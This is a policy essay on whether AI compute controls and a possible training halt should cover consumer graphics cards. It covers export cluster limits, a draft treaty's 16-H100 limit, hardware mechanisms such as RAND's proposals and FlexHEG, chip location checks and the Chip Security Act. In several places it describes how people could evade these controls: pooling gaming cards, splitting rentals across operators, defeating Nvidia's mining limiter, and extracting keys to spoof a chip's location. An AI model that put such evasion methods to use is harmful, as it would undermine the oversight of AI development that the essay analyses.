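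The card counts above will go out of date, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that each year software improvements reduce the computing needed about threefold, while the computing power a dollar buys grows by a factor of 1.3.

Suppose a model takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train at the end of 2026, and that number then falls by two-thirds each year. The number of RTX 5090s needed would fall from the 245,500 in the table to about 27,000 at the end of 2028 and about 1,000 at the end of 2031. Faster cards from Nvidia would reduce the number further.

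The actual decline may well be slower for small training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new techniques help large runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique makes a run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations four times as efficient but a run of 10<sup>20</sup> operations only 1.1 times as efficient. An improvement that a leading company measures on its huge runs may therefore do less for someone with a few thousand gaming cards.

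The cost of running models has fallen even faster. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), a report for Epoch AI, compared the cheapest way of reaching given scores on five tests of mathematics, science and games, and found that the cost fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye 2026) gives the example of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam, which cost about 30 cents per question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

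The cost of reaching a given score falls more slowly as the capability ages. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports that it falls by about 66% per quarter when the score is new and by 32% per quarter after two years. Over a year, the first rate cuts the cost 75-fold and the second less than fivefold.

These figures don't directly measure what a gaming PC can do. Part of the drop in price comes from competition and from data centres serving many users more efficiently, neither of which helps someone with one card. A PC benefits mainly when a smaller model reaches the same score, because it then fits in the PC's memory. Companies also tune their models for popular tests, so the scores can overstate real ability. Even so, a 13-fold annual fall in price suggests that tasks which need a server full of accelerators today will often be possible on a single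 consumer machine within a few years.

Whether AI work on uncontrolled consumer hardware matters depends on what the control is for. Aarne and Petrie argue that more efficient methods also help whoever has the most computing power, so the best-equipped developers stay ahead and can use their better models to defend against misuse of weaker ones. On this view, regulators should monitor the most advanced current models and can ignore older capabilities as they spread to consumer hardware. The same reasoning can apply to an export control meant to keep a rival behind.

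A halt can't rely on this, because its purpose is to stop the best models from improving. If efficiency research continued while everyone stayed below a fixed computing limit, AI would still advance, and more of the work could be done on exempt hardware. backslashN raises a similar objection to Plan A, a proposal to publish algorithmic advances on the assumption that governments would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If leading models need fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner than the proposal allows for.

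### Whether an agreement should exempt consumer cards

Aarne and Petrie make the most developed case for exempting consumer GPUs. They propose an international system in which AI chips carry a secure processor that can prove how owners use the chips. Consumer GPUs might exceed the system's performance thresholds, but Aarne and Petrie think governments could probably exempt them, provided the governments made reasonable efforts to stop anyone from stockpiling the cards for clusters.

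One of their reasons is that there are probably too few gaming cards for a stockpile to be a serious threat. They rely on the IAPS study, which concluded that a stockpile would fall short of the leading companies. But according to the same study, a buyer might obtain millions of cards, and 153,500 to 245,500 RTX 5090s could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days. Anthropic's disclosure makes their argument considerably weaker than it was in 2025, because several of the best models of 2026 evidently needed no more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

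Their argument about visibility is stronger. A buyer becomes easier to notice as its share of all gaming cards grows, and intelligence agencies and data-centre inspectors would probably notice a state or large company using many of them. If necessary, inspectors could ask distributors to document that a random sample of cards had gone to ordinary consumers. Such checks would be cheap and affect few gamers, but they would work less well against a government that controlled the distributors or began buying years before the agreement.

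Aarne and Petrie accept that malicious groups could still use consumer cards to run models or fine-tune them (adjust a finished model with a small amount of extra training). They expect the danger to be limited as long as developers keep the weights of powerful models secure. Securing weights protects against theft, but it does not help with models whose weights developers have already published.

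They also point out that recalling cards people already own would be impractical. If even small amounts of computing turned out to be dangerous, a ban on new consumer cards would barely hinder a malicious group, because it could use old ones. Governments would have to rely on police and intelligence agencies with or without the ban, and the ban would harm trade and ordinary users.

Scher and Thiergart are more worried. They warn that pooling gaming GPUs, if it allowed effective training, "would pose major problems" for an agreement, and that measures against it could invade people's privacy. Cryptocurrency mining shows that owners will pool their computers if there is money in it. Like Aarne and Petrie, Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to detect most large attempts. The main disagreement is over how much computing an agreement can safely leave unmonitored.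 Scher and Thiergart think even data centres with only a few thousand AI chips may need monitoring, because the violators they have in mind are governments.

Barnett and Scher favour an eventual worldwide halt, but their *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists which computing hardware to monitor as an open question. The answer probably differs by type of consumer device. Banning the top few gaming cards would annoy some gamers and professionals, while a ban that included ordinary laptops would be so disruptive that few governments would agree to it.

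For now, it is better to exempt consumer cards and monitor bulk purchases. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations still takes so many RTX 5090s that officials have a good chance of noticing, and nearly all gamers buy one card at a time. This is probably enough for an export control for several years. A halt that exempted consumer cards would also need a limit on efficiency research or a plan for what to do as AI training takes fewer cards. If 1,000 existing cards became enough, monitoring bulk sales would no longer help much, because a buyer could collect that many second-hand.

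## Limits on cluster size and limits built into the chip

A gamer needs one graphics card, while a large training run needs a data centre full of them. A government could therefore regulate how much computing power someone gathers in one place, whatever kind of chip supplies it. It could also require chipmakers to build in limits, so that a card works normally in a gaming PC but not in a large cluster.

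Cluster limits largely avoid the problem of classifying products, at least for people with only a few cards. Built-in limits appear to avoid it too, but they tend to bring it back because someone has to decide which chips should have them.

### The November 2026 limit on data centres

The remote-computing control in the November 2026 export rule is a cluster limit. A foreign data centre can provide companies from China, Macau and other arms-embargoed countries with up to 12 million "aggregate TPP", the sum of the individual chips' TPP scores, before its chip suppliers need a licence.

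The National Law Review converts the limit into 758 H100s, or 95 servers with eight H100s each. Reaching the same limit takes 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s or 1,790 RTX 5090 gaming cards.

That is a fairly small data centre. The H100s would draw about half a megawatt, whereas guidance for exporters from May 2025 called for close scrutiny of sites above 10 megawatts. But the limit applies only to the computing power that the restricted companies can use, so a site with 50,000 H100s stays below it if Chinese customers rent 700 of them and other customers use the rest.

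At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s could perform about 2.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 90 days, roughly a ninth of the number used to train GPT-4. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations would take them more than ten years. The limit therefore rules out renting enough chips at one site for a very large training run, but it leaves plenty of capacity for running trained models.

An operator can't avoid the limit by dividing its chips among several buildings. Morrison Foerster explains that sites count together if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s from each of several unrelated operators. If it connected them for one training run, the sites would probably count as linked. But it could run separate copies of a finished model without connecting them, which might let it get around the limit.

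The control also continues after delivery. National Law Review notes that chips already installed abroad can come under the rule if the data centre later starts serving restricted customers above the limit. This provision applies to data centres, so it does not affect a gamer who resells an RTX 5090.

Spillover is more likely for businesses that use graphics hardware on a large scale. The rule counts computing power whatever its purpose, except in systems that only recommend products or content. Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026) predicts that this exception will help some social media and shopping companies. Animation has no such exception. If a render farm in Malaysia used 1,800 RTX 5090s to render films for a Chinese studio, its supplier would need a licence even if nobody ran an AI model on them. The supplier would not need one for RTX 5080s, which are not on the AI chip list.

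A different provision could affect smaller farms. The Bureau of Industry and Security now interprets a 2023 control as covering any data centre where a restricted company is the main remote user. Holland & Knight report that this means using more than half of the total computing power. Because the test depends on the share used rather than the amount, it could apply to a farm with 50 RTX 5090s if one Chinese studio used most of them. Morrison Foerster call some of the bureau's claims about earlier data-centre arrangements contestable.

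### How small is small enough to ignore

Sastry and colleagues want governments to leave small-scale computing alone. They argue that the greatest risks come from models that need industrial quantities of computing, and that rules for small users would intrude on privacy and hinder research for little benefit. They want governments to revisit any threshold as technology changes, and do not propose a permanent one.

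President Biden's 2023 executive order set the reporting threshold for computing clusters at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, which equals about 101,000 H100s or 239,000 RTX 5090s at peak 16-bit speed. No university laboratory or film studio had a cluster near that size, so small users did not have to report theirs.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI, set a far lower limit in the draft treaty it published in November 2025. The draft defines a "covered chip cluster" as a set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Chips count as one set if they are in the same place, if the links between their machines carry more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they work together over a network. Countries would have to keep covered clusters in declared facilities, where inspectors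 could monitor them.

The number 16 makes more sense alongside the draft's ban on training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would need five years for such a run, so someone with an exempt cluster could break the ban only very slowly.

The table below shows how many chips it takes to exceed each limit. The figures for the draft treaty assume that gaming cards count as AI chips and that inspectors compare chips by TPP.

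| Chip | TPP each | Number that exceeds the 2026 export limit | Number that exceeds the draft treaty's limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 8 |
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | about 15,840 | 758 | 17 |
| RTX PRO 6000 | about 8,060 | about 1,490 | 32 |
| RTX 5090 | 6,704 | 1,790 | 38 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 2,271 | 48 |
| RTX 5080 | about 3,600 | not on the AI chip list | about 71 |

TPP overstates the training speed of gaming cards, because they train in a half-speed mode that it doesn't account for. If the cards were measured by their speed in that mode, it would take 76 RTX 5090s instead of 38 to exceed the draft treaty's limit.

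### A gamer, a laboratory and a rendering studio

Suppose a gamer has one RTX 5090, a university laboratory has three servers with eight H100s each, and a rendering studio has 200 RTX 5090s.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | 2023 executive order | 2026 export limit | Draft treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer | 0.4 | far below | far below | far below |
| University laboratory | 24 | far below | 3% of the limit | above |
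| Rendering studio | 85 | far below | 11% of the limit | above, if gaming cards count |

The export limit applies to the laboratory or studio only if it is outside the United States and supplies computing power to the restricted companies. Most such laboratories and studios would have no reason to calculate their TPP.

Under the draft treaty, the laboratory would have to give up one of its three servers or move its chips to a monitored facility and use them remotely. It could keep the other two servers because they hold 16 H100s, the most the treaty allows. This considerable burden may be acceptable for a halt, because the chips in university laboratories are real AI accelerators and there are many such laboratories.

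The studio's position depends on the definition of an AI chip. MIRI's draft includes GPUs and allows for hardware that people can repurpose for AI, but it leaves the precise definition to an annex. A cluster limit therefore still requires some classification of products, but mistakes matter much less because they affect only people who own dozens of cards.

If a rule counts all chips in the same place, an internet café with 40 RTX 5090 gaming PCs might qualify as a cluster, and so might a shop's stockroom. Negotiators could avoid this by giving gaming cards a separate, higher limit. Three hundred RTX 5090s at 25% utilisation would need about two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations, so a limit of 300 cards per owner and site would spare such businesses while keeping a banned training run slow. Inspectors would have to watch for owners who spread their cards across many sites, and they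 would have no single site to inspect if people pooled home PCs over the internet.

Cluster limits become outdated more slowly than limits on individual chips. The TPP of Nvidia's best gaming card nearly tripled between 2020 and 2025. At that pace, a single card would first exceed the draft treaty's cluster limit in about 2040.

Better algorithms could shorten this period drastically. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling threefold a year, a government would have to lower its limit at the same rate to hold AI ability constant. Starting from 16 H100s, the limit would fall below one RTX 5090 in a little over three years, and would then cover gaming PCs. MIRI's draft also restricts research into more efficient AI, which would slow this process if countries could enforce the restriction.

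### What RAND proposed

A government can enforce a cluster limit by inspecting data centres, but inspectors may miss some. In its October 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public for technical ways to stop people from combining large numbers of restricted chips to train powerful AI models. A chip with such a safeguard might qualify for an exemption from the controls.

RAND, an American research organisation, responded in January 2024 with *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Kulp, Gonzales, Smith and colleagues. They proposed two mechanisms.

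Under a proposal called "fixed set", the maker would assign each GPU to a group, and the GPU could exchange data at high speed only with other members of that group. A gamer with one card would not notice the restriction. A buyer could use a small group for research or graphics but could not join thousands of groups into a training cluster.

The other, "offline licensing", restricts how much work a chip can do. The chip would come with a licence for a certain amount of computing and would stop or slow down once it had used this up. The owner would then need a new licence, a file with a digital signature that only the licensing authority could produce. The chip could check the signature without an internet connection.

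Fixed sets suit consumer hardware better in principle, because they target the main difference between a gaming PC and a training cluster. But they are easier to build into accelerators than into gaming cards. An H200 has a dedicated connection to other GPUs, so Nvidia could restrict only that connection. An RTX 5090 communicates only through its slot. Game textures and AI training data both arrive there, usually through the PC's central processor, and the card has no simple way to identify the source.

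Nvidia could slow the whole slot instead. Games would run only slightly slower, since reviewers who ran the RTX 5090 at a quarter of its normal slot speed measured losses of only a few percent. For the model with 14 billion weights, sending one full set of changes would take 1.75 seconds instead of 0.44. This delay would hamper training but not prevent it, because developers can exchange changes less often, as they do over the internet. A slower slot would do almost nothing to stop a company from running a separate copy of a finished model on each card.

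Offline licensing would work on a gaming card, but it would burden the card's owner more. Running a game and running an AI model both consist largely of arithmetic, so a simple meter would count them alike. Either gamers would have to renew their licences or the maker would have to exempt gaming cards, and an exemption would require the kind of product definition that the mechanism was supposed to replace.

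### Nvidia's attempt to slow cryptocurrency mining

Nvidia has already sold gaming cards that slowed down for an unwanted use. In early 2021, people who mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying graphics cards faster than shops could restock them. Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would mine Ethereum at about half its natural speed. It later extended the restriction to new versions of several faster cards, under the name Lite Hash Rate. (The hash rate is the speed at which a card makes the calculations that mining requires.)

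The card's software slowed the card when it detected the pattern of memory use and arithmetic characteristic of Ethereum mining. Nvidia promised that games would run at full speed and that a secure check between the driver, the chip and its built-in firmware would stop anyone from removing the limit. It offered miners a separate line of processors without display outputs.

Nvidia's limit on mining speed did not measurably slow games. Gamers who mined when they weren't playing lost about half their mining income, and their used cards were worth less to miners. Gamers also benefited less than they had hoped, because graphics cards still sold well above list price for most of 2021. Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a test driver that disabled the limit on the RTX 3060, and by May 2022 miners had software that restored full mining speed.

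A limit on AI would be harder to design than the limit on Ethereum mining. Mining used one fixed algorithm that no game resembled. AI developers change their programs constantly, and games increasingly run neural networks too. Software that slowed all heavy matrix arithmetic would also slow the features that Nvidia advertises to gamers. If the software slowed only the particular AI programs it recognised, developers would rewrite those programs to avoid detection.

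A restriction built into the circuits avoids the need to guess what a program is doing. One example is Nvidia's halving of the speed of calculations that keep running totals in 32 bits, which has apparently lasted through three generations of gaming cards. It hardly affects games, which can tolerate small rounding errors. But AI developers can partly get around it by keeping 16-bit totals for short stretches and adding those up separately in 32 bits. As with the slot, the restriction makes gaming cards worse for AI but not useless.

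### Flexible guarantees

Aarne and Petrie's proposal for an international system relies on a more ambitious design called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. Each AI accelerator would have a separate secure processor that checks the chip's work against a set of rules. Both would sit inside an enclosure that disables the chip if someone tampers with it.

When an owner started a training run, the secure processors would first verify that the other chips in the cluster were following the same rules. They could then count the operations and either stop the run at an agreed limit or produce signed evidence that it had stayed below it. The owner would not have to show inspectors the model or the data. Governments could update the rules later, but only with all the approvals the system required.

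The flexibility of FlexHEG chips helps small users. A government could let owners run whatever they like on groups of up to, say, 16 chips and demand evidence only from larger groups. A fixed set of chips would impose a similar limit permanently, but the owner of a FlexHEG chip could connect it to a bigger cluster by accepting stricter rules.

All this would require secure hardware that can withstand attack by a government that has the chip, a laboratory and years to work on it. No chipmaker sells a GPU with the complete system. Adding it to every gaming card would be expensive, which is another reason to exempt consumer GPUs, as Aarne and Petrie propose. But their system would then need a definition of a consumer GPU, as the export rules do.

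### How a chip can prove its location

Location verification is much closer to practical use. It lets the maker or a government determine roughly where a chip is, which helps them find accelerators that smugglers have moved to China, but it doesn't limit what the chip can do.

The most widely discussed method of verifying a chip's location relies on the speed of light. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes a trusted "landmark" server that sends a signal to a chip and measures how long the reply takes. The chip proves its identity in the reply using a secret key stored inside it.

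Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so each millisecond of round-trip time corresponds to at most about 100 kilometres of distance. Suppose a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur contacts a chip that is meant to be in the same city. If the chip replies within 10 milliseconds, it is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. A chip in Shenzhen, some 2,500 kilometres away, would take at least about 25 milliseconds to reply.

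The owner can delay a reply to make the chip look farther away, but can't speed up the signal to make it look closer. A smuggler would have to extract the secret key and install it in a device near the landmark server, or stop answering. A lack of replies doesn't prove smuggling, because a data centre may be offline for repairs, but it gives investigators a reason to visit.

Researchers have demonstrated the method on Nvidia's H100. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia built its own version as optional software, using security functions already in its latest data-centre GPUs. Nvidia introduced this tool, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia said on 30 November 2026 it would require some AI cloud providers outside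 the United States to use the tool. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, a small part of the millions Nvidia has sold. Nvidia also plans to check customers' sites in person after delivery.

Location checks and ordinary inspections are therefore the only mechanisms considered here that a government could require now for existing accelerators. Neither shows whether a chip is running a game or training a model. They help enforce a rule about AI chips once someone has defined which chips count, but they don't restrict an owner who legally bought a warehouse full of gaming cards.

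### Which products the Chip Security Act covers

The US Congress may soon require such checks for exported AI chips. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and a House committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the Senate's version of the annual defence bill would include it.

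Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last lawmaker whose approval the measure needed agreed on 3 December 2026 to include it in the final defence bill with minimal changes. Congress has not yet passed that bill, but it has passed one every year for more than half a century.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the House in June, would give the Commerce Department one year to require a security mechanism on covered products that exporters send abroad. The department could choose location checks by signal, inspections at the buyer's site, regular sworn statements by trustworthy owners, or another method that reliably shows a chip has not gone to a forbidden country. The department could also keep a register of each exported product's location and current user.

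The text starts with the export-control entries for AI chips and the computers that contain them, and adds functionally equivalent items. It excludes anything the maker neither designed nor marketed for data centres, as well as central processors and chips that mainly route network traffic. The department would have to keep adjusting the definition so that it covered only data-centre products.

| Product | On the AI chip list? | Position under the June 2026 text |
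|---|---|---|
| H200 accelerator | yes | covered |
| L40S server card | yes | covered |
| RTX PRO 6000, server edition | yes | probably covered |
| RTX PRO 6000, workstation edition | yes | probably excluded |
| RTX 5090 or a gaming PC containing one | yes | excluded |
| RTX 5080, ordinary laptops and phones | no | excluded |

Servers that their makers sell only for film rendering are a borderline case. The definition excludes products that are not for data centres, so it would not exclude these servers. But another clause says that the Act does not direct the department to demand mechanisms for products that are not for *AI* data centres, and that clause would apply to them. The department would have to settle in its regulations whether these servers need the mechanisms.

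Like the export rules, the Act would spare consumers by relying on how the maker designs and markets the product. A false label would let an exporter avoid tracking, but the chip might still need an export licence.

The text also says that nothing in the Act directs the department to require a kill switch, a block on use outside a permitted area, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. The Act does not direct the department to apply the requirements to products inside the United States either. These clauses leave some room for later changes, since the department would have to assess stronger mechanisms within two years and could require those it considered appropriate. Consumer products are more firmly protected because the definition excludes them.

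### Objections from owners

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association called the Act's requirements for location checks new, untested and potentially unworkable, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026). But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do such checks. He said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm it. Nvidia's decision in November to require Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to argue that location checks are unworkable for data-centre chips, though the company has not shown that the tool can defeat determined smugglers.

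Privacy would matter more if the checks reached home computers. A register of data-centre chips mostly concerns companies, whereas a register of gaming cards would show where millions of people live. The signal method reveals only an approximate area, and the operator of any online game already gets a player's approximate location from the internet connection. But a player can disconnect from the game or hide the connection's address, while the owner of a card that had to report its position would have no such choice. Sastry and colleagues want compute policies to protect privacy as well as exempt small users, and for gaming cards the exemption is the more dependable protection.

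China's internet regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could give the United States secret access to Chinese computers, which Nvidia denies. TRT World reports that security specialists think a maker can build location checks without compromising the chip or its customers' confidentiality. That view is reasonable for a system that only replies to a signal, particularly if outsiders can examine the software. Chinese buyers may remain unconvinced as long as an American company controls the updates.

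A mechanism that can disable the chip is more dangerous. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, argued in August 2025 that a built-in kill switch would give hackers and hostile governments a permanent vulnerability to exploit. Supporters of hardware limits reply that phones and bank cards already contain secure processors, and that a chip can require a valid licence without giving anyone remote control of it. Even without remote control, many chips could stop at once if the licensing authority lost its signing key or a software error rejected valid licences. A data centre has engineers to deal with this, but a gaming PC owner would probably have to return the card to the shop.

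The effect on an ordinary owner depends on the mechanism. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, found signal-based checks to be the cheapest of the Act's main options, since they need little more than software and servers. They would be harder to implement on GeForce cards, which lack the security functions that Nvidia's data-centre version uses. A tamper-resistant enclosure would cost more and make repairs difficult. Licences could complicate second-hand sales if the new owner had to register, or if the chip had used up its allowance.

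Exempting consumer cards resolves most of these objections, but Nvidia uses the same die for the RTX 5090 and the RTX PRO 6000, so a licensing circuit added for the PRO 6000's server edition would also be in the gaming card. Nvidia could permanently disable the circuit at the factory, as it does with spare cores. However, a government that feared stockpiles of gaming cards might prefer to be able to activate it later, which would worry owners.

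Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate and to verify it before connecting. The bill would not cover gaming cards if it copied the Chip Security Act's definition, but if it used the AI chip list without the exclusion for consumer products, the owner of an RTX 5090 would need a valid licence to play games on it.
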